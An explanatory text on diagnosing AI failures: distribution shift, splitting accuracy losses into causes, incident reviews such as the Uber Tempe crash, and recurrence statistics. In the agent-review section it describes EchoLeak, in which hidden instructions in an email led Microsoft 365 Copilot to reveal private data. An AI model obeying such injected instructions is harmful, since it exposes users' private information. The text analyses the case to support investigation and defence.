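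A software fault can look like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. But if the software fails to match users to their listening records, it may fill the gaps with zeros, which makes active users look inactive. The model's input data show the same fall in activity in both cases. Retraining may help if people's habits have changed, but a matching failure has to be fixed in the data pipeline.

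Leest and colleagues simulated a real change in behaviour and a matching failure, and estimated the model's F1 score, which measures classification quality from 0 to 1, in each case. A method that assumes the population has changed was off by 0.01 when it had, and by 0.16 when the matching had failed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 after a matching failure, but by 0.41 after a real change in behaviour. Assuming the wrong cause gave worse estimates than assuming that performance had not changed.

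Systems built around language models have more parts that can break. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. In one, a scheduled job changed the software that turns stored documents into numbers for searching, but nobody updated the matching software for users' questions. The search then returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Someone who saw only the questions and the wrong answers might easily have blamed unusual questions. Yu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, analysed 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and traced 45.7% to the environment or infrastructure. The share may well be different for errors that cause serious harm.

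When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography model alongside normal care at 12 NHS sites, on 9,266 cases, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the model's decision threshold. But a shift in scores does not prove that the images have changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in the number of sick patients can move the scores in much the same way as a change in the images, and that methods designed to correct for a new scanner fail in that case. An organisation that realigns the scores without checking why they shifted could introduce a new error.

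### Splitting a fall in accuracy into its causes

When a model does worse on a whole group of cases, the organisation can estimate how much of the fall comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and right answers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a method for this. However, the organisation can compare the relation in training with the relation in use only for inputs that occur in both. If the training data has nobody over 25, the organisation cannot use it to tell whether the relation has changed for people of 60.

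Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ under the training relation, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error on the same input under the relation that holds in use. Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The rise in error then splits exactly into three parts:

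$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard, familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

Suppose a model's error rate is 4% in training conditions and 10% in use. On inputs found in both settings, the error rate is 5% under the old relation between inputs and outcomes and 5.5% under the new one. Of the 6-percentage-point rise, 1 point comes from a larger share of hard but familiar cases, 0.5 from the changed relation and 4.5 from unfamiliar inputs.

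Nobody can draw examples directly from $S$, so the method trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. The method then gives extra weight to training cases that resemble deployment cases, and vice versa. It requires correct answers for a sample of both training and deployment cases, though usually far fewer than training a new model would take.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They created each kind of shift and then tried the matching remedy.

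| Main source of the fall | Remedy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar inputs became more common | Give those examples more weight in training | With people up to 25 over-represented in training, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80% |
| The relation changed | Add a missing variable, or collect new labelled data | A model trained in West Virginia was 61% accurate in Maryland, and 70% after they added education to its inputs |
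| Unfamiliar inputs | Collect examples of them and retrain | With nobody over 25 in training, adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73% |

The wrong remedy wastes money and can leave the fault in place. More census records from West Virginia would have done little to improve the model's performance in Maryland as long as the model had no information about education.

An apparent "changed relation" may come from a variable the model lacks, as it did with education in the Maryland case. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated, so the same recorded details went with different chances of having a job. The failed matching of listening records also looks like a changed relation, because a recorded zero no longer means what it used to.

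With images, the second classifier may be able to tell every new input from every old one, which leaves no shared inputs for the method to compare. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the model's features instead of the raw images, but the answer then depends on the features. They studied a satellite photograph classifier trained to make the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary model, less of its loss came from changed features, as intended, but much more came from a changed relation between features and answers, and it did no better on the new images. They also caution that the line between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary, so an organisation should not base a decision on a small difference between them.

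### When the training data is vast and undisclosed

An outside investigator usually cannot search the training data of a general-purpose language model. Even a developer who can search it has to decide what counts as similar to the input. A question about a drug dose may share every word with thousands of web pages and still combine them in a way that none of those pages does. These models also go through several stages of training, so a type of question may be common in the web text but absent from the examples used to train the model to answer.

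Researchers face the same uncertainty. Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detection methods but excluded large pre-trained models such as CLIP, which links images to text. The training data for these models probably included the test images or very similar ones, so the researchers could not have told which images were unfamiliar to the models.

One of the scores that researchers use for text is perplexity, which measures how surprising a passage is to the model. For a text of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

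$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

*AP-OOD* (2026) compares perplexity with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on a model that summarises texts. The comparison is possible because the researchers know which dataset was used to train the model to summarise, and can treat that dataset as in-distribution. Outsiders have no such reference set for a commercial chatbot. Another limitation is that perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a model can still get a plainly worded question wrong.

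Other methods have their own drawbacks. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reviews several, including one that compares the probabilities from a base model with those from a version trained further for a particular task. This takes a lot of computing and assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. Another trains a detector on artificial outliers, which helps only if someone anticipated the right kind. Output-based scores also do badly on language. Li and colleagues used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on familiar sentence pairs. A cut-off that accepted 95% of those pairs as familiar also accepted more than 92% of the pairs from each of two other datasets.

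For such models, it is more useful to ask where the model goes wrong, as Guérin and colleagues do, and this requires no access to the training data. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. An investigator can change the drug, the unit, the patient's age and the language of the question, one at a time, and run each version through the same model many times. If the error recurs across many drugs when the question uses an old-fashioned unit of weight, the organisation has found a failure class it can restrict and repair. It can only guess whether such units were rare in the training data unless the developer checks. The investigator should also run the question without any retrieved documents, since the dose may have come from one of them.

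### Testing the new scanner

The hospital's developer replays the missed scan on the preserved model. The image that reached the model matches the one in the log, and the model again gives a 95% probability of "healthy", so a software fault before the image reached the model is unlikely. Two radiologists who have not seen the model's output agree that the condition is visible, so the label is right. The logs also show that nobody overrode a warning.

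The developer then searches its training data and finds many scans from the same manufacturer but none with the new machine's image-processing software. The Mahalanobis distance of 16.25 is consistent with that finding, but neither shows that the processing caused the miss.

The scanner has stored its original data, so the developer can process the same scan again with one setting changed at a time. For this patient, changing the noise reduction makes almost no difference, but restoring the older contrast setting moves the scan's features from (1, 2) to (4, 0.2) and raises the model's estimated probability of disease from 5% to 82%. The hospital can also check the contrast setting by imaging a standard test object on both machines. UK breast-screening services routinely do this kind of check with an object called the TORMAM phantom, and *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* used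 images of it to compare machines across the country. A phantom reveals differences in processing, but measuring what the model misses still requires images of real patients.

Re-reading all 3,000 scans shows that the model missed nine of 30 sick patients. Suppose a lower threshold for this scanner would catch six of the nine with few extra false alarms. Then the model still ranks most sick patients above healthy ones, and many of the misses come from using a threshold set for other scanners. Catching the other three may require new training data, or the model may have missed them on any scanner. Nine cases are too few for a reliable split of the kind Cai and colleagues propose. To get more, the developer would have to pool results from other hospitals with the same scanner.

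## The incident review: finding causes beyond the model

The tests on the hospital's new scanner show how the model came to miss nine patients. Reviewers also need to find out why the hospital network connected the scanner without first checking the model's accuracy on its images, and why nobody noticed a problem in the 30 days it took to read those 3,000 scans. To do this, they examine the decisions of the people who built, bought and supervised the system.

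### How a review proceeds

A review starts with terms of reference, a short document that sets out what the reviewers should explain, which records they may see and who will receive their report. If the hospital asks only why the model missed one patient, the reviewers will probably stop at the contrast setting. If it also asks how the scanner came into use, they can examine the purchase, the contract with the developer and the lack of a local test.

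The reviewers need enough independence to criticise the people who appointed them. *RCA²*, a 2015 guide to hospital reviews from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, advises keeping anyone involved in the event off the review team, though the team should interview them. The engineers who trained an AI model understand it best, so the reviewers need their help but should not let them decide the findings. An organisation can also hire outsiders, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in 2023. Public bodies investigate some accidents too. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and is independent of the road-safety regulator NHTSA. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car, the NTSB criticised NHTSA and the state of Arizona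 as well as Uber.

The reviewers then build a timeline from logs, messages and interviews. It should begin well before the error, with decisions such as buying the scanner, and record what each person knew at the time. This helps limit hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened.

Reviewers use the timeline to identify contributing factors, meaning conditions that made the error more likely or its consequences worse. Each finding should state the evidence for a factor and how certain the reviewers are. Recording what they ruled out also helps. The NTSB found that neither fatigue nor a mechanical fault played a part in the Uber crash, so others did not have to pursue those explanations.

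Finally, every action needs an owner, a date and a way to check that it worked. "Improve scanner testing" has none of these. The hospital could instead make the head of radiology responsible for ensuring, by 1 March, that no new scanner sends images to the model until radiologists have checked the model's results on a sample of patients.

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but it addresses each recommendation to a particular body and follows it up. The NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA on 11 December 2019 asking for a response to the Uber recommendations within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days. A prompt reply does not mean the recipient has made the change, so somebody has to keep checking.

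### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

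| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, but did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then predicted that she would move along the next lane |
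| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Registered an imminent collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car moving at 39 mph.

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but failed to predict where she was going. It made its predictions from an object's earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. It also was not designed to account for the chance that a pedestrian might cross the road somewhere other than a crossing. It could sometimes infer such a path from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman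 as one.

By the time the software detected the danger, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software would recheck the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce its severity.

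Removing the delay might have achieved little by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Over the last 1.2 seconds, braking within that limit would have reduced the car's speed by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second},$$

or 8 mph. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began, so it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, immediate braking under the new limit would have brought the impact speed down to about 23 mph.

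The Volvo had its own factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may be too favourable, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

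The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

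Uber had done little to counter that effect. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

### What a review of the classifier would have missed

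Training the model on more pictures of people pushing bicycles at night might have prevented this crash, since the software could sometimes predict a crossing path for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. But engineers who looked only at the changing classifications might have settled on that fix and missed other weaknesses. The next time the model kept reclassifying an object, the software would still have discarded the object's tracking history and delayed its response, and the operator might again have been distracted. Most of Uber's later changes addressed these weaknesses.

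| Weakness before the crash | What Uber changed |
|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its classification changed | It now keeps them |
| It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from crossings | It can now predict that they will |
| It delayed emergency braking, and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | It brakes without the delay, even if it cannot avoid the collision |
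| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on, after Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system takes priority |
| One operator worked alone, with little supervision | Two people ride in the car, and a camera system alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away |
| The company had no safety department | It created one and began to set up a formal safety management system |

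The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which was to improve the classifier. In two of them, it asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies that test self-driving cars, and to evaluate those assessments. In another two, it asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state vehicle authorities to encourage other states to do the same. Its only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up its safety management system.

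A wider review also shows what the organisation already knew. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect pedestrians crossing the road away from marked crossings, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. One part of the company was preparing staff for a hazard that its software was not designed to account for, and testing the classifier would not have revealed this.

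### Five whys, fault trees and CAST

Reviewers can use several methods to trace causes, and the choice affects what they find. "Five whys", which Toyota made popular, starts with the harmful event and repeatedly asks why it happened. In Tempe, the car hit the woman because it did not brake in time. It did not brake because it had not predicted her path, and it had not predicted her path because it kept discarding her earlier positions. This method takes an hour or two and gets beyond the first explanation, but a single chain of questions misses causes that lie on another chain. A reviewer could also have asked why the operator did not brake, and followed the answers to her phone, the unwatched cameras and the loss of the second operator.

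A fault tree shows several chains of causes at once. The analyst puts the harmful event at the top and works down through everything that could lead to it. Branches meet at an "or" gate if any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and at an "and" gate if all of them are needed. The crash required both the software and the operator to fail, so those branches meet at an "and" gate. If the failures are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both happen.

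Suppose that the software mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and that an attentive operator misses one in 100 of those. These are invented figures. The tree then gives

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If the operator looks away 34% of the time and misses every hazard while doing so, the chance that she fails rises to

$$0.34 + 0.66\times 0.01 \approx 0.35,$$

and the combined probability to about one in 2,900. This is roughly 35 times the original estimate. The two failures are also linked, because more reliable software makes the operator less watchful. A fault tree can represent this, but only if the analyst thinks of it. It is also poor at describing influences such as a company's pressure to put more cars on the road.

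*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Reviewers draw a diagram of everyone and everything responsible for keeping the system safe, from the software up to the regulator, including the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back. For each one, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that eroded over the years. Reviewers applying CAST to the Tempe crash would notice that Uber's managers banned operators from using phones but received almost no information about whether operators obeyed.

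| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Five whys | One chain of causes behind a simple failure | Other chains, and causes that the team does not already suspect |
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures, and safeguards that depend on each other | Organisational pressures, and links that the analyst has not thought of |
| CAST | Gaps in supervision, communication and management | Precise probabilities; it also takes much more time and access |

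MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes, warns against "root cause seduction". Believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault and fix it without changing the process that produced it. The warning also applies to the explanation "the input was out of distribution", which can be true and still leave most of the causes unexamined.

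CAST suits a death or a serious near miss but would be excessive for every misread scan. Five whys may be enough for small errors if the team follows more than one chain of causes. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), guidance for the energy industry, advises organisations to set clear priorities for which incidents and near misses to investigate.

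### Blameless review and the problem of accountability

In a blameless review, the reviewers assume that people did what seemed sensible with the information they had, and try to understand why it seemed sensible. The organisation promises not to punish honest mistakes, mainly so that people will report them. A technician who skipped a scanner test because patients were waiting will probably admit it only if doing so is safe, and without that admission the hospital may never learn that its schedule left no time for testing.

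Discipline had not stopped Uber's operators from breaking its phone rules. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 of them doing so. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, yet in March another operator streamed a show throughout her trip. After the crash, she told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The phone and tablet records contradicted her account, which is a reason for reviewers not to rely on interviews alone.

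Critics object that blameless reviews can weaken accountability. If managers remove a safeguard to save money and the review concludes that "the process failed", nobody may have to answer for the decision. People who were hurt may see this as an evasion. The concern is greater when an AI developer reviews its own failure, because it has an interest in presenting its own choice as an unexpected technical problem.

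Defenders reply that only the search for causes should be blameless, and that disciplinary action, lawsuits and regulation can go ahead separately. *RCA²* excludes crimes, deliberately unsafe acts and drug or alcohol abuse from the hospital review and refers them to other procedures. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in damages suits. The agency still attributed the crash partly to Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and listed the decisions behind that judgement.

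The reply is convincing only if those separate procedures reach the people who had the most control. After the Tempe crash, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. A blameless review can therefore leave junior staff at risk of punishment while managers face no consequences, unless it identifies their decisions and makes managers responsible for the repairs.

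### Reviewing errors by AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, email accounts and payment services. An agent's error may come from the model, from a web page it read, or from a tool that stopped working. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from the study of human error in fields such as aviation and sorts the possible causes into three groups.

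| Group | What it includes | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and human feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Those instructions, logs from each software component, technical documentation, and a history of changes |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty or overly powerful tool, and missing, false or malicious information | The user's request, the material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
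| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

The agent's reasoning, answers and actions also help with the other two groups, as do timestamps and exact version numbers.

Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" to describe the point at which visible behaviour went wrong, without implying that agents think as people do. Suppose a user asks an agent to add payments to a website. If the agent overlooks existing payment code, it has failed to notice something. If it finds the code but does not recognise that a subscription must charge customers repeatedly, it has failed to understand. The distinction is also useful outside language models. In these terms, Waymo's car in San Antonio noticed the flood but chose the wrong action.

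Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information, without the user doing anything. The system factor was that the surrounding software neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the reply. The contextual factor was the malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error was less certain, since Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

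These two possibilities could need different repairs, but investigators cannot tell them apart from the public record. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the full logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after its fix. Even the reasoning would not be conclusive, because a model's written explanation does not always match how it reached its answer.

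Complete logs may also contain private messages and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues recommend two levels of disclosure. The incident report would give the exact version, basic information about the tools and a redacted log, while the developer would keep the full records for investigators who ask for them. They acknowledge that the scheme currently depends largely on companies' cooperation, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive. The framework lists possible causes to check, and EchoLeak is only a partial test of it.

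### Strong and weak corrective actions

A thorough review can still fail to produce effective change. *RCA²* ranks corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Strong actions change the equipment or process so that the safe course happens by default, while weak ones ask people to be more careful. The table applies this ranking to the two cases.

| Strength | Typical actions | At the hospital | At Uber |
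|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler processes, and controls that make the unsafe action impossible | Software blocks images from any scanner that radiologists have not yet tested with the model | Volvo's emergency braking stays on while the car drives itself |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, backup safeguards and software improvements | Staff complete a checklist before connecting a scanner | A second person rides in the car |
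| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies and double-checks | An email reminds staff that new scanners may affect the model | Operators sign a separate phone policy |

*RCA²* calls for each review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Weak actions are popular because they are quick and cheap and rarely require a senior manager to give anything up. They can still be useful as a supplement. For example, Uber's operators needed training to take control of a car safely, whatever else the company changed.

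The ranking concerns the type of action, so a strong action aimed at the wrong cause will still fail. If the hospital blocks untested scanners but the model misses just as many patients on the old ones, the block will not help. Strong actions can also create new risks. A block with no emergency override might delay an urgent scan, and Uber introduced its braking delay to prevent a different danger, sudden stops in response to false alarms. Reviewers should therefore test an action against both the original event and ordinary cases before adopting it. Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

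### Whether reviews prevent recurrence

The best evidence on incident reviews comes from hospitals, and it is discouraging. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) examined 21 studies of these reviews. Only two showed, to some extent, that the reviews improved safety. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covered 302 reviews over eight years at one US academic institution. Training was the most commonly proposed solution, at 20%, and several kinds of event kept happening despite repeated reviews.

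These results do not prove that reviews are useless, because serious errors of one kind are rare and hospitals seldom have a comparison group that carried out no reviews. If an error happened about once a year on average before a review, there is a 37% chance that it will not happen in the following year even if the review changed nothing. A year without the error is therefore weak evidence that the review worked, and one further error does not show that it failed.

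*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons why the reviews may disappoint. The name encourages people to look for a single cause. Investigators often lack time and training, and managers may influence what goes into the report. Many of the actions that result are weak, and hospitals do not always check whether staff have carried them out. Each review also tends to cover one event at one hospital, so nobody sees patterns across events and hospitals. Some problems need action from several organisations, and each expects another to take the lead.

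Organisations can address most of this criticism by conducting reviews better, but one organisation alone will find it harder to overcome the limits of reviewing a single event. If five hospitals each miss one diagnosis after installing the same scanner, each may attribute its error to chance. Pooling the cases could reveal the cause. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to recommend safer practices. They credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply, though its contribution is hard to separate from that of other improvements in medicine.

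AI has no comparable system. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap. Databases use different categories of cause and harm, and none of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes has been applied to all its entries. There is also no agreement on whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several, or on how to count one model's errors across many customers. Until people agree on how to count incidents, they cannot compare how often failures recur before and after a review at different organisations.

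Automated monitoring will not find all the missing cases either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also want organisations to keep records of who approved a system, which risks the approvers accepted and which safeguards they relied on. The hospital would need such records to find out why nobody tested the scanner.

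Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a common reporting template. Trout and colleagues would add a financial incentive by having insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymised incident database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity would make it easier for companies to admit mistakes, but harder for outsiders to check whether a particular company had corrected them.

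## When an organisation calls the event an edge case

Some reviewers conclude that the error was an edge case, meaning a situation so rare and so far from the system's ordinary work that little needs to change. They are sometimes right, but the conclusion is convenient for anyone who would otherwise have to pay for a repair. Organisations also often reach it soon after a single event, when they know very little about how often the error will happen again.

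Whether an event counts as an edge case also depends on how specifically someone describes it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. The car will encounter many children in rain gear, though it may never encounter that exact scene again. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, happen in situations too common to count as edge cases.

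### The case for the label

Every system that works in an open environment will fail somewhere. Engineers who spend a month on a situation that arises once in ten years cannot spend that month on one that arises every day. If each occurrence does the same harm, working on the common one prevents more harm. Pausing the system also harms the people who rely on it.

A repair can do more harm than the error it fixes. Suppose a model misses an unusual kind of tumour once in 100,000 scans, and making it sensitive enough to catch that tumour adds false alarms on 1% of scans. For each extra tumour caught, the hospital would send about 1,000 healthy patients for further tests. If those tests include biopsies, some patients will suffer complications.

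Carmakers face the same trade-off with automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) cites a 2011 research report that found these systems could not reliably respond to vehicles crossing from the side. Making them respond might have caused more unnecessary braking, the same danger that led Uber to add its one-second delay.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how a developer might justify leaving some edge cases unhandled. The developer would monitor aggressively for unusual situations and respond to near misses before a similar situation caused a loss. This approach depends on failures happening one at a time. A storm can put many cars in front of floodwater on the same afternoon, so the developer would also have to show that one trigger could not cause many failures at once.

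### How often the error may happen again

The recurrence rate is the expected number of failures of the same kind per use, mile or day. After one failure in $n$ uses, the natural estimate is $1/n$, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Statisticians usually describe the number of rare, independent events with a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of failures is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda}$ and the chance of seeing exactly one is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of $\lambda$ at which one failure or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

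$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \approx 5.57.$$

The lower end is the value at which one failure or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$1-e^{-\lambda}=0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \approx 0.025.$$

If one error has occurred in $n$ uses, the interval for the recurrence rate is $0.025/n$ to $5.57/n$. The true rate could be more than five times the natural estimate of $1/n$, or about one-fortieth of it.

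In the hospital example, the network cannot tell from one known miss in 3,000 scans whether the error is rare. That count gives a range of miss rates from one in 120,000 to about one in 540. The new scanner produces 36,500 scans a year, so the network should expect anything from one miss every three years to 68 misses a year. If the network stopped counting because of the miss, the upper end drops to $3.7/n$, or about 45 misses a year.

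The interval accounts only for chance, not for failures that nobody noticed, which can matter more. Radiologists found nine misses on re-reading, or one in 333 scans, which is above the top of the interval. The rate per scan also understates the problem, because only 30 of the patients in those 3,000 scans had the condition, and the model missed 30% of them.

Bringing the upper end below one in 10,000 would require 55,700 scans with no second miss, which would take this scanner about a year and a half. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that ordinary random testing may use almost all its tests on safe, uninformative cases. Testers can learn faster by concentrating on conditions close to failure, as long as they then correct for how rarely those conditions occur. The hospital could collect scans of patients already known to have the condition, who make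 up only 1% of the patients it normally scans.

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how much the system is used. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that carmakers had learned to aim for accuracy nearer 99.997% than 99.9%. At 36,500 scans a year, the new scanner would make about 37 errors with 99.9% accuracy and about one with 99.997%. A rate that is acceptable in a small trial may be unacceptable after a few years of growth. NHTSA's 2016 investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system covered 43,781 cars. Its next major investigation of the system covered about two million cars by the time it ended. If the failure rate per car had stayed the same, there would have been about 46 times as many failures.

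### Situations nobody has seen yet

An organisation may fix the situation that caused the error and assume that few others remain. It can check this assumption with the Good-Turing estimate, which gives the chance that the next observation will belong to a type nobody has recorded.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 observed road situations into types, and 400 of the types occur exactly once. Take one of the 10,000 observations away at random. The remaining 9,999 contain no other example of its type only if it was one of those 400, and the chance of that is

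$$\frac{400}{10{,}000}=4\%.$$

The observation taken away stands in for the next one, so about one new situation in 25 should be of an unseen type.

The algebra leads to the same result. Let $p_i$ be the probability of type $i$. The chance that $N-1$ observations all miss type $i$ and that the next one belongs to it is $p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over all types gives the chance that the next observation is new:

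$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

The expected number of types seen exactly once in $N$ observations is

$$E[N_1]=N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the first sum, so $N_1/N$ estimates the chance of something new.

The estimate depends on how finely people divide situations into types. If every combination of weather, road and clothing counts as a type, almost every observation will be new, while with broad types such as "pedestrian", almost none will be. The engineers must therefore fix the categories before counting. The estimate also assumes that future situations come from the same source as past ones, so it fails when a robotaxi company enters a new city or a hospital buys a new scanner. It does not measure danger, because a system may handle most new situations correctly.

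Koopman (2018) uses invented figures to show why unseen situations matter for safety. In both of his examples, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test for a billion miles and fix everything they find. The last row applies the Good-Turing estimate to his figures.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between occurrences of each kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
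| What testers see in a billion miles | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind, before the fixes | Almost 0 | About 99% |

In the second example, the engineers fix about 1,000 faults and barely improve the car. Each kind of surprise looks like an edge case because it occurs once in 100 billion miles, but together the surprises are as common as in the first example. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have about 100 surprises a year, almost all different. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events make up a large share of the total.

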